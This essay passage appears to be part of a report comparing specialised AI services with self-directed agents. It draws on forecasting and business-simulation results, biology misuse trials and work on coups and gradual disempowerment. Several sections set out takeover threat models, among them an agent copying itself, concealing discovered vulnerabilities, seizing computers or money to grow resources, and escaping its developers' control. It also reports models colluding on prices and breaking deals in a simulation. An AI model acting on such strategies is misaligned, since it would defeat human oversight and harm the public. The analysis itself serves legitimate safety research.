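Executive pay complicates the argument further. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the rest of the population, and cognitive ability, the interview score and height together explained only about a tenth of that premium. Companies seem to be paying for something the army didn't measure, such as experience, connections or judgement. If an AI could learn it, the returns might be very large. Barak and Edelman acknowledged that companies might do better with more intelligent executives, but thought this implausible because companies that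 pay so much would already be hiring them. Their reasoning assumes boards can tell who would do better, but Adams and colleagues concluded that the relevant skills are hard to measure.

Barak and Edelman also noted that leaders who succeed in one setting often fail in another, as Steve Jobs did at the computer company NeXT between his two periods at Apple. Kosoy replied that circumstances affect every kind of performance, but that a large enough difference in talent can still be decisive.

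The scores also compare people only with one another. Human abilities fall within a narrow range, and an AI's might be far outside it. Barak and Edelman expected no sudden change beyond that range, because they thought people had long ago passed a threshold after which achievement depends more on the resources of a whole society, including its computers, than on any individual mind. Their argument is a reason to compare an AI with people who have AI, but it doesn't show how much a very fast planner could add to a society's resources.

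### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting contests now directly measure how well AI predicts events. They usually use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Someone who was always 91% sure, and right 91% of the time, would score about 0.08. The institute expected AI to match superforecasters in late 2026.

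It happened slightly sooner. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final probability.

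The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that those forecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although teams that discuss and update usually do better. It also suggested that some AI systems may mostly copy prediction markets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objections are reasonable.

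Contests with current human forecasters avoid the problem of old forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting site, beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer contest, professionals still took the top four places on the individual leaderboard. In a separate Metaculus contest that summer, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

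Most of these questions resolve within weeks or months, so they are much closer to the middle zone where skill helps than to ten-year strategy. People and AI may be nearly tied because both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, which would support Barak and Edelman, or because AI is only briefly level with people on its way past them. If AI systems pulled well ahead over the next year or two, that would show human experts had not been near the limit.

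Strategy also requires causal forecasts, which predict the effect of an action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes these from ordinary forecasts and from conditional ones, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. A company that cuts its prices may then lose sales because it was already in trouble, so an accurate conditional forecast could mislead its managers about the effect of price cuts.

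The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander in November that AI was probably still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real company.

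### How long a task AI can finish

An agent that runs a long plan must also keep working without losing track of it. METR measures something close to this by timing skilled people on software tasks, then estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-2, from 2019, that length was about two seconds. It was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR had earlier found that the length doubled roughly every seven months.

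METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks and different testing software, and most of the results were within the earlier margins of error. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so a model with a time horizon of 14.5 hours would need about seven doublings to reach year-long tasks. At seven months per doubling, that would take a little over four years from February 2026. However, these figures are based on a 50% success rate, and at 80% the time horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about an hour.

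These results show that AI is rapidly getting better at carrying out long projects. They provide much less evidence about long-range strategy. A software task has a clear test of success and no rivals who respond to each move, and a model could complete a year's worth of programming without predicting anything about the next year.

### AI in charge of a business

Business simulations more closely resemble the work of an AI chief executive. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports an earlier finding that language models outperformed people in simplified strategic simulations with well-defined payoffs, and suggests this is partly because a model can draw on millions of comparable cases. Longer and messier simulations are harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and must handle stock, prices, daily fees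 and dishonest suppliers.

In a competitive version, three models ran rival vending machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models clearly took their rivals into account, but an agreement that collapsed so quickly is weak evidence of long-range planning.

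Other simulations have the agent run a whole company. In *YC-Bench* (2026), it runs a startup for a simulated year, choosing clients and assigning work to employees with different skills. The agent's score is the money left at the end, so it may wait hundreds of turns to learn whether an early decision was good. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) extends the period to 500 days and adds marketing, budgets and a changing market that the agent can only partly observe. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each finished with more than their starting $1 million, but every model did worse than a simple program with fixed rules.

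That result is weaker support than it seems for Barak and Edelman, who expected simple rules to do as well as sophisticated planning at long range. If intelligence had merely stopped helping, the models should have roughly matched the program, but they did worse. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models still struggle to combine planning, information-gathering and adaptation. The test therefore shows that the models of June 2026 were poor executives, but not how much a good one would gain. If newer models beat the fixed rules by a wide margin, that would be evidence that planning skill improves results over at least 500 days.

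Real businesses have been harder still. In February 2026, Futurism described an experiment in which one AI agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. More recent agents have managed physical shops. The news aggregator Distill Intelligence reports that one of them, Mona, made 44,000 kronor in sales and accepted a loss on an event to gain publicity. Hypothesis 2 depends on this kind of decision, accepting a loss now for a possible gain later, but we can't judge from a sales figure whether it paid off.

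## Could people with specialised systems keep pace with a self-directed agent?

A self-directed agent might have advantages over people besides better long-range planning. In her 2022 essay, Grace looked for them by comparing an agent with a person who has equally good tools. She also cared about the size of the gap, because if agents were only slightly ahead, people would lose control slowly, and governments could offset the difference by subsidising human work or putting AI systems at an economic disadvantage.

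### What an agent gains over a person with tools

Grace listed three possible advantages of agents. The most basic is that an equivalent tool may not exist, because training a system to do certain tasks well might always produce an agent. Software is a partial example. The best coding systems are agents, but they mostly work on assigned goals, so people can still use them.

An agent can also take the final goal into account at every step. A tool that designs a bracket from a list of dimensions can't suggest a different machine that would need no bracket. People can narrow this gap by telling a system what the work is for, as users of coding agents often do.

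Finally, an agent can use its abilities directly, while a person with a specialised system has to work through an interface. Similarly, a person who is quick at mental arithmetic uses the skill more often and more smoothly than someone who has to get out a calculator. Grace thought this mattered mainly for brief, fast, unimportant tasks. Spending 20 seconds getting out a calculator doubles the time needed for a 20-second price comparison in a supermarket, but adds less than 0.02% to a 30-hour mortgage decision. She suggested that agents might therefore do best in rapid dealings with people and in fast-changing strategic situations, while people with tools did most of the large one-off jobs, such as advanced science.

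Large jobs often consist of small ones, though. If people consult a tool 10,000 times during a research project, 20-second delays add up to about 56 hours, and by Amdahl's law these delays take up a larger share of the total time as the other steps get faster. By 2026, people were handing whole research problems to general models instead of consulting a tool at each step. Grace's view of advanced science as a job for tools has not held up well, although people still choose most of the problems.

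### Shared knowledge and room for improvement

Grace also doubted that human power comes from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person in America today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from knowledge and equipment that many people built up over a long time. Someone twice as intelligent as anyone else gets a larger share of the technology everyone can buy, rather than technology that is twice as good.

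She applied this to weapons. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. An agent that did the work of 100 people would have added 0.1% to the project's labour.

An AI system can draw on the same knowledge as people, and Grace guessed that it would be better than them at absorbing written information and at coordinating. But people also get their power from jobs, money, legal rights and the trust of others, all of which they could withhold from an AI. Any money an AI's work earns normally goes to its owners.

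The argument is weaker for problems where a whole society can do no better than its best member. If the hardest mathematics problem anyone can solve is at level 9, the first AI to solve one at level 10 has overtaken everybody. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was an example. The Manhattan Project comparison also applies only to a single agent, and not to 100,000 copies of it. Grace accepted that the outcome could depend on quantity. She wrote that AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

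Even great intelligence is of little use where there is no room to improve. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and Grace guessed that forks already provide 95% of the value they could. In chaotic systems such as the weather, the limits of prediction soon restrict how much better planning can help. She saw more room for improvement in work limited by the speed of thought, in tasks that people do by clumsy methods, and in contests, where a small lead can be enough to win. Overall, she guessed that there is a lot of room, though she didn't think this was obvious.

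A struggle with a hostile agent would be a contest, and contests are among the cases where extra ability is most likely to matter. However, both sides can improve. Grace imagined superhuman prosecutors facing superhuman defence lawyers, with courts reaching much the same verdicts as before.

Grace also pointed out that more intelligent beings don't always dominate less intelligent ones. Elephants do not rule gnats, and Mensa, the high-IQ society, is not a major force in the world. Humans are the obvious counterexample, but she attributed their dominance over other animals mostly to shared knowledge. If she was right, an agent that shared knowledge among its copies faster than people do would have much the same advantage over us.

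### Great capabilities without a monopoly

Bostrom used the word "superpower" for an overwhelming advantage in one of six areas: improving intelligence, economic production, technology, strategy, hacking and social manipulation. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler also pointed out that this means no more than one agent can have a particular superpower at a time.

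Drexler proposed the word "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. He thinks advanced AI will certainly bring supercapabilities, but a superpower also requires everyone else to be far behind. For example, an AI that can break into any computer system that existed in 2019 has a supercapability, but it doesn't have a superpower if defenders have used equally good AI to rebuild their systems.

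He expected powerful AI services to exist before any self-directed general agent, and he doubted that one system would ever contain most of the world's AI capacity. But he acknowledged that automated research could open a wide gap between the leading developer and the next. If that happened, the leader might gain a monopoly, whether it was a company, a government or an agent that had escaped their control.

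Drexler thought a prepared world could live safely alongside superhuman agents that did not share its values. He described four steps:

1. AI systems compete in designing attacks and defences. The simulations favour the attackers in the kinds of ability they have, but give the defenders much larger quantities of resources.
2. People put the best defences in place, with plenty of equipment and computing power, before a hostile agent exists.
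3. Continuous surveillance sets an upper limit on the physical capabilities that any untrustworthy party could have built up.
4. Security services use ample resources to block threats, guided by what the design competitions showed.

These steps would not require anyone to give an AI the right values, because the defences would work whatever the attacker's goal. But they depend heavily on timing. Drexler assumed that preparation would go unopposed and could draw on a whole civilisation's resources. Countries that distrust one another might see a rival's preparation as a threat, especially since many of today's defences, such as nuclear deterrence, rely on offensive weapons. The surveillance could also become oppressive. Drexler acknowledged that crude security measures might require strict limits on what people could own or do, and that his sketch left many questions unexplored.

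### The same tools, more copies and a single goal

A self-directed agent could use the same specialised systems as people, so those systems would give neither side an advantage, and the agent would still make decisions faster. Studies of people working with AI suggest that the person often adds little once the AI is much more capable. Similarly, cars replaced horses even though breeding and better horseshoes had improved horses.

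This reply is strong when people direct every step themselves, but weaker when they give a general agent a goal and let it use the tools, because they then have a fast decision-maker too.

The reply is also a problem for a defence that relies on specialised systems alone. To counter a capable strategist, people would want a system that could predict how a plan would affect computers, markets, armies and public opinion, and search for a better one. That system would really be a general one, like the coordinator that Ngo expected Drexler's services to need.

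A self-directed agent also has the advantage of being able to copy itself. It could transfer its files to another data centre in hours, while a human expert takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Every copy needs chips and electricity, however, so the agent's computing power limits how many copies it can run. People can copy the AI systems they control but not themselves, so the agent gains most where human judgement is the scarce resource.

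Copies of one agent may also coordinate more easily than people do. A hundred companies and governments form 4,950 pairs, and each pair may need contracts, inspections or years of experience before the two sides trust each other. Copies with the same goal could skip most of this, but they would not necessarily have the same goal. If an agent mainly wants to preserve itself, each copy may want to preserve only itself, and the copies could become rivals. Identical copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool all of them.

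### The strategy-stealing assumption

If people can do whatever the agent does, a large initial advantage in resources should protect them. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) set out the assumption this argument needs in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. For any strategy that an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size must have a comparable strategy that gains them "a similar amount of flexible influence". Flexible influence, such as money or computing power, can be used for many purposes, including ones people have not decided on yet.

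The name comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, an extra piece never hurts a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy, so both players would be certain to win. That is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

Christiano's version begins with an AI that controls 1% of the world's resources while people control the other 99%. If the people split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and equally effective at using them, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, and people would together keep about 99% of all influence.

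He did not think the assumption was always true, and much of his essay is about ways it could fail. He thought the most important was that alignment may be difficult. An agent can gain influence by building a more intelligent AI that shares its goals, but people can't copy that strategy unless they can build an AI that shares theirs. People are also more fragile than software. An agent might survive an epidemic or a ruined environment that people could not, so some threats available to the agent would be useless to people. It may also be easier for the agent to manipulate people than for people to manipulate the agent.

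People may also fail to compete when they could. In reply to a comment, Christiano worried that people would hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Those who care little about the distant future might spend their resources early, while a patient agent saved and invested.

Wei Dai, one of the commenters, raised the deeper objection that people make mistakes about how to get what they want. A safe AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than an agent that plans without such restraint, and the agent may also exploit the mistakes. Wei Dai concluded that respecting people's immediate wishes conflicts with competing over the long term.

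Christiano answered that he had in mind broader instructions than "start a car company". A person could tell the AI to make money and to ensure that the person stayed in control of the company and its profits. The AI would then use everything it knew about which resources are valuable. Wei Dai replied that Christiano seemed to assume narrow instructions when arguing that the AI was safe and much broader ones when arguing that it was competitive.

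In that exchange, Christiano was relying on an AI that can plan over a long horizon and acts for people. A tool that performs one task can satisfy a narrow wish, but no collection of such tools will gain flexible influence unless someone decides how to combine them. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore applies better to people with trustworthy general agents than to people with only specialised tools.

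### An illustrative model of resources

A simple model can show how large an advantage people would need. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose people hold *r* times the agent's resources, such as money, computing power and equipment. They use them with relative efficiency *e*, where 1 means that they get as much out of each unit as the agent does. Defence costs *k* times as much as the attack it has to stop. People keep pace as long as:

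*r* × *e* ≥ *k*

Suppose people have 100 times the agent's resources (*r* = 100), close to the ratio in Christiano's example. If they devote a fifth of their resources to defence, lose half of that effort because rivals duplicate work and withhold information, and lose half of the remainder waiting for approvals, their efficiency *e* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. Then *r* × *e* is 5, so people can defend themselves if defence takes twice the resources of attack, but not if it takes 20 times as much. To succeed in the second case, they would need either 400 times the agent's resources or an efficiency of 0.2.

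The position can also change quickly. The table assumes that the agent's resources double every month and people's double every two months.

| Months | Agent's resources | People's resources | *r* | *r* × *e* | Do people keep pace if *k* is 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 141 | 71 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 50 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | 283 | 35 | 1.8 | No |

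At those rates, *r* halves every two months, and the margin is gone after about 2.6 months. If people had started with 1,000 times the agent's resources instead of 100, they would have gained less than seven months. If their resources had also doubled every month, the margin would never have shrunk. A lasting difference in growth rates therefore matters more than the starting ratio.

Monthly doubling would be extremely fast for anything that requires new factories. An agent might manage it for a while by stealing money or taking over existing computers, but their owners would have a chance to notice. Drexler's third step, surveillance, is partly meant to catch such growth early. Grace observes that an AI's earnings go to its owners, so an agent might also struggle to build up resources openly.

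The model leaves out some of the agent's advantages. The agent can choose where to attack, so people have to keep pace even in the field where *k* is highest. A single successful attack might also do damage that no later defence could repair. But people can use some of their head start to lower *k*, which makes every later attack harder. Two cases from late 2026 show how that might work.

### Security proofs for 123 software libraries

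Software has often been harder to defend than to attack, because an attacker needs only one flaw and the defender has to remove them all. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) warned that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs and that the standard defences are no longer enough. It described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs that certain kinds of failure could not happen in 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many other programs use.

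Developers had already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could only ever try a tiny share of these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

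The project turned each fuzz test into a mathematical statement of what should never happen. Claude then had to prove that statement for the compiled program, the version that a chip runs. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them, which is a classic way for attackers to take control of a program.

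A program checked the work, as with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so nobody had to read 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that such a checker is a small, verified program. People can therefore accept a valid proof even if they don't trust the AI that wrote it.

The Anthropic proofs apply only to 239 specified entry points to the libraries and to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a chip design that few phones or personal computers use. They show that the test programs won't crash or misuse memory, but not that the libraries do everything their users want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argued that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right statement to prove. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the point holds for any proof. An untrustworthy AI could write a valid proof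 of a statement that doesn't rule out the flaw it wants to keep.

Even with these limits, the project is an example of lowering *k*. Drexler mentioned in 2019 that practical operating systems could already offer mathematical guarantees of security, citing seL4. Verifying its core took experts 20 person-years, so few developers could do the same. If AI does most of the verification work, one proof can protect everyone who uses the library in the way the proof assumes. An attacker can't defeat that protection by searching harder for the same kind of flaw.

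The attacker can still exploit software without proofs, stolen passwords or employees who can be tricked. Developers also have to produce new proofs when they change the code, and users have to install the corrected versions. The case shows that defenders can close off one type of attack, but this falls well short of making a whole computer system safe.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

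Cryptography is less favourable to defenders. One mathematical discovery can threaten every system that uses a particular method, and the owners of all those systems then have to replace that method.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They see no immediate threat to the public.

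Neither company had a superpower in Bostrom's sense, because the other had made a discovery of the same kind. That makes monopoly less of a worry, but if two laboratories could do this within months, a third might soon do it without telling anyone. The statement notes that American laboratories are not the only ones.

A replacement was already available. Cryptographers had spent years developing "post-quantum" methods, meant to resist future quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST published the first finished standards in 2024. The newly found weaknesses do not affect these methods, which rest on different mathematics. This work closely resembled the preparation Drexler recommended, although it was meant for a different threat. Without it, defenders would have had to invent and test new methods before they could begin to install them.

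Installation is still slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. The last of their systems could therefore switch nearly seven months after the announcement. In that time, the agent in the model would double its resources almost seven times. Most organisations have less money and expertise than these two companies and are likely to take longer.

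Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. If a message has to stay secret for ten years and an attack becomes practical after three, anyone who stored a copy can read it for the last seven, however quickly the sender upgrades. The agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

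Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that researchers expect the attacks to improve. He concludes that the measure of readiness is how easily an organisation can change methods, not how much it trusts any one of them. In the model's terms, this flexibility lowers the cost of responding to the next discovery as well as this one, which would be useful against an agent whose next discovery nobody could predict.

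### General models and simple checkers

Both cases suggest that people can use AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does, but they give only limited support for relying on specialised AI. Claude is a general model. Anthropic and OpenAI have not described the models behind the cryptographic discoveries, but both companies' leading models are general. Nobody has shown that a specialised prover or code-breaking system could have done the same work.

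The specialised parts were mostly ordinary software and mathematics. The proof checker does one job, has no goals beyond it, and is simple enough for people to verify. The fuzz tests supplied the statements to prove, and the post-quantum standards supplied replacements for the weakened methods. In these cases people did well by assigning a goal to a powerful general model and using simple tools to limit how much they had to trust it.

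The defenders also faced no self-directed agent. They had early access to the strongest models, and those models reported what they found. If the most capable model were itself self-directed, it might discover a weakness first and could conceal it, giving the agent the head start. Drexler's independent checks would help only if developers had another model that was nearly as capable and did not share the first one's goals. A proof checker can reject a hostile agent's false proof but can't reveal a weakness the agent conceals.

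## What catastrophes can specialised systems cause without goals of their own?

Drexler did not think people would be safe if they never built a self-directed agent, even though they would not have to defend themselves against one. He listed five dangers of a world with powerful AI services, two of which involve agents. People could use the services to build a dangerous agent, or connected services might begin to behave like one. In a later note, he wrote that his model anticipates a world in which dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

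The other three dangers do not require such an agent. AI services could help people who already want to do harm. They could disrupt employment, privacy or military security even when used for legitimate purposes. They could also be seductive, such as when companies use AI to make games more addictive or to find appealing messages, true or not.

If a system has no goals of its own, any harmful intent must come from people, such as a user who misuses it or a leader or faction that uses it to seize power. People could also gradually lose their influence without anyone intending harm, because competition pushes institutions to depend on AI. General systems working on assigned goals could cause all of these outcomes too, and most of the evidence from 2026 concerns general systems.

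### Misuse in biology

Biology is the usual example of catastrophic misuse, because an engineered disease could spread far beyond its release site. Two kinds of AI are relevant. Specialised design models work directly on genes and proteins, for instance by proposing a new protein with a desired property. General assistants answer questions, plan work and troubleshoot. The researcher Jonas Sandbrink suggested in 2023 that assistants would mainly increase the number of people able to cause harm, while design models would increase the harm that skilled people could do.

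The two kinds also need different safeguards. A company that runs an assistant on its own computers can read requests, refuse some and ban users. A design model typically receives a biological sequence instead of a sentence, so there may be no stated purpose to judge. Researchers have also published many such models for anyone to download. Controls then have to come later, for example when a company that makes DNA to order checks the customer and the sequence.

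This division is becoming less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life-science model that OpenAI tested on both solving laboratory problems and predicting how proteins function. General agents can also run specialised software for users who couldn't operate it themselves.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models helped beginners in a real laboratory, whereas most tests of AI's biological knowledge consist of written questions. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly chose 77 who could use the leading language models as well as the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

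The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The language models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks.

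| Completion of the central tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it succeeded, so the difference means very little. Other results suggested some benefit. In growing cells, the easiest of the central tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

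The models helped least when participants had to choose materials, because they often made mistakes that a beginner could not spot. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better than text does.

The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests don't translate directly into help for novices. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help, because with so few successes it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the central tasks. The conditions also differed from those of a real attempt, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. The trial tested only novices, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

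It also did not measure how many people would try. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and tripled the number of people who made one, there would be 4.2 times as many successes.

### How the laboratories rated their 2026 models

The leading companies now treat their models as more dangerous than the trial's result might suggest. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

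In mid-2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between the two thresholds, but said this judgement was "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating, again with some uncertainty. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

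OpenAI's ratings are similar. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models received a "High" rating for biology and chemistry. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, "High" meant roughly the same as Anthropic's lower threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for the next level, "Critical".

These ratings depend on tests that are hard to repeat quickly. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying on labour-intensive evaluations. As far as the reviewers knew, the company's newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May. Anthropic rated two successive Mythos models in September and November, leaving barely enough time between them for a trial as long as Hong's.

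Outside testers can catch some problems before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no clear jump in biological ability. But when SecureBio tested an early version with its separate filters switched off, the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. Versions with the full safeguards refused these requests throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version whose model refused every such request.

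Stricter filters also block legitimate research. Suppose one request in a million is malicious, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block about 10,000 innocent requests for every malicious one submitted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce such errors, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. In the example, an 85% cut would leave about 1,500 wrongful blocks per malicious request. Anthropic also gives vetted biomedical researchers access to Mythos, the same underlying model as the public Fable but without some of its safeguards.

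### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

A malicious individual is limited by money and access, but a head of government or of a leading AI company may have plenty of both. Tom Davidson and colleagues warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power. They are especially concerned about AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

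Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that soldiers, police and officials can refuse, and that even a dictator can't antagonise them too much. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If obedient machines replace 90 of those people, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. Real refusals are not independent, because people watch what their colleagues do, and a coup can survive a few refusals. Even so, replacing people with machines removes a protection that doesn't depend on the law.

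This route doesn't require a general system, because surveillance software and autonomous weapons can be specialised. The intent comes from the people giving the orders, and the danger is greater when the system follows those orders perfectly.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. If AI did nearly all paid work, income would go mainly to the owners of AI and other capital, and governments could collect their taxes from a few large companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore what they want. Owners and officials would not need to plan this outcome, and they might have little reason to prevent it.

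### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues think that even the people at the top could eventually lose control. They call this process "gradual disempowerment", and argue for it in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems can't function without human work and thought.
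3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. Problems spread between systems, as when a company uses profits from automation to lobby against limits on automation.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to secure what they need to live.

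The drift comes from competition. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. Each choice to delegate can be reasonable by itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win customers while their output reflects human values less well, work could drift away from what people want even with a person still involved.

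Prosperity could make workers' loss of economic influence harder to notice. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American GDP has been around 60% for over a century. If that share fell to 10% while the economy grew tenfold, workers' total income would rise by two-thirds, but their share of economic influence would fall to a sixth of its former level.

This argument depends on AI that can replace people almost everywhere. A few specialised systems would not be enough, because when earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved to other work. Drexler's services could collectively replace people this widely, even if none of them were a general system or a self-directed agent. His seductive services would add to the problem, because people might welcome the systems that were reducing their influence.

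### Would everyone lose power?

Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the argument, as stated, leads to power being concentrated among some people, unless the AI systems are also misaligned (pursuing aims that people did not want). Wages might disappear, but people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it. People with money would also keep deciding which culture was worth producing.

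He found it hardest to see how the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would lose control. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guessed that everyone being disempowered despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Because the process is gradual, he also expected people to understand it better and respond more effectively once it had begun.

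In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors identified the main point of disagreement as whether collective action problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter. States in an arms race might use AI diplomats to negotiate a settlement. But the diplomats might compete to make binding threats first, or conclude that a complicated agreement could eventually leave their own side powerless. The author was unsure which would happen.

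Davidson's reply is persuasive about who would lose power first, but it offers little reassurance to anyone outside the small group that would keep power. It may also rely too much on formal authority, which a person can hold without having real control. For example, the British government acts in the king's name, but he decides almost none of what it does.

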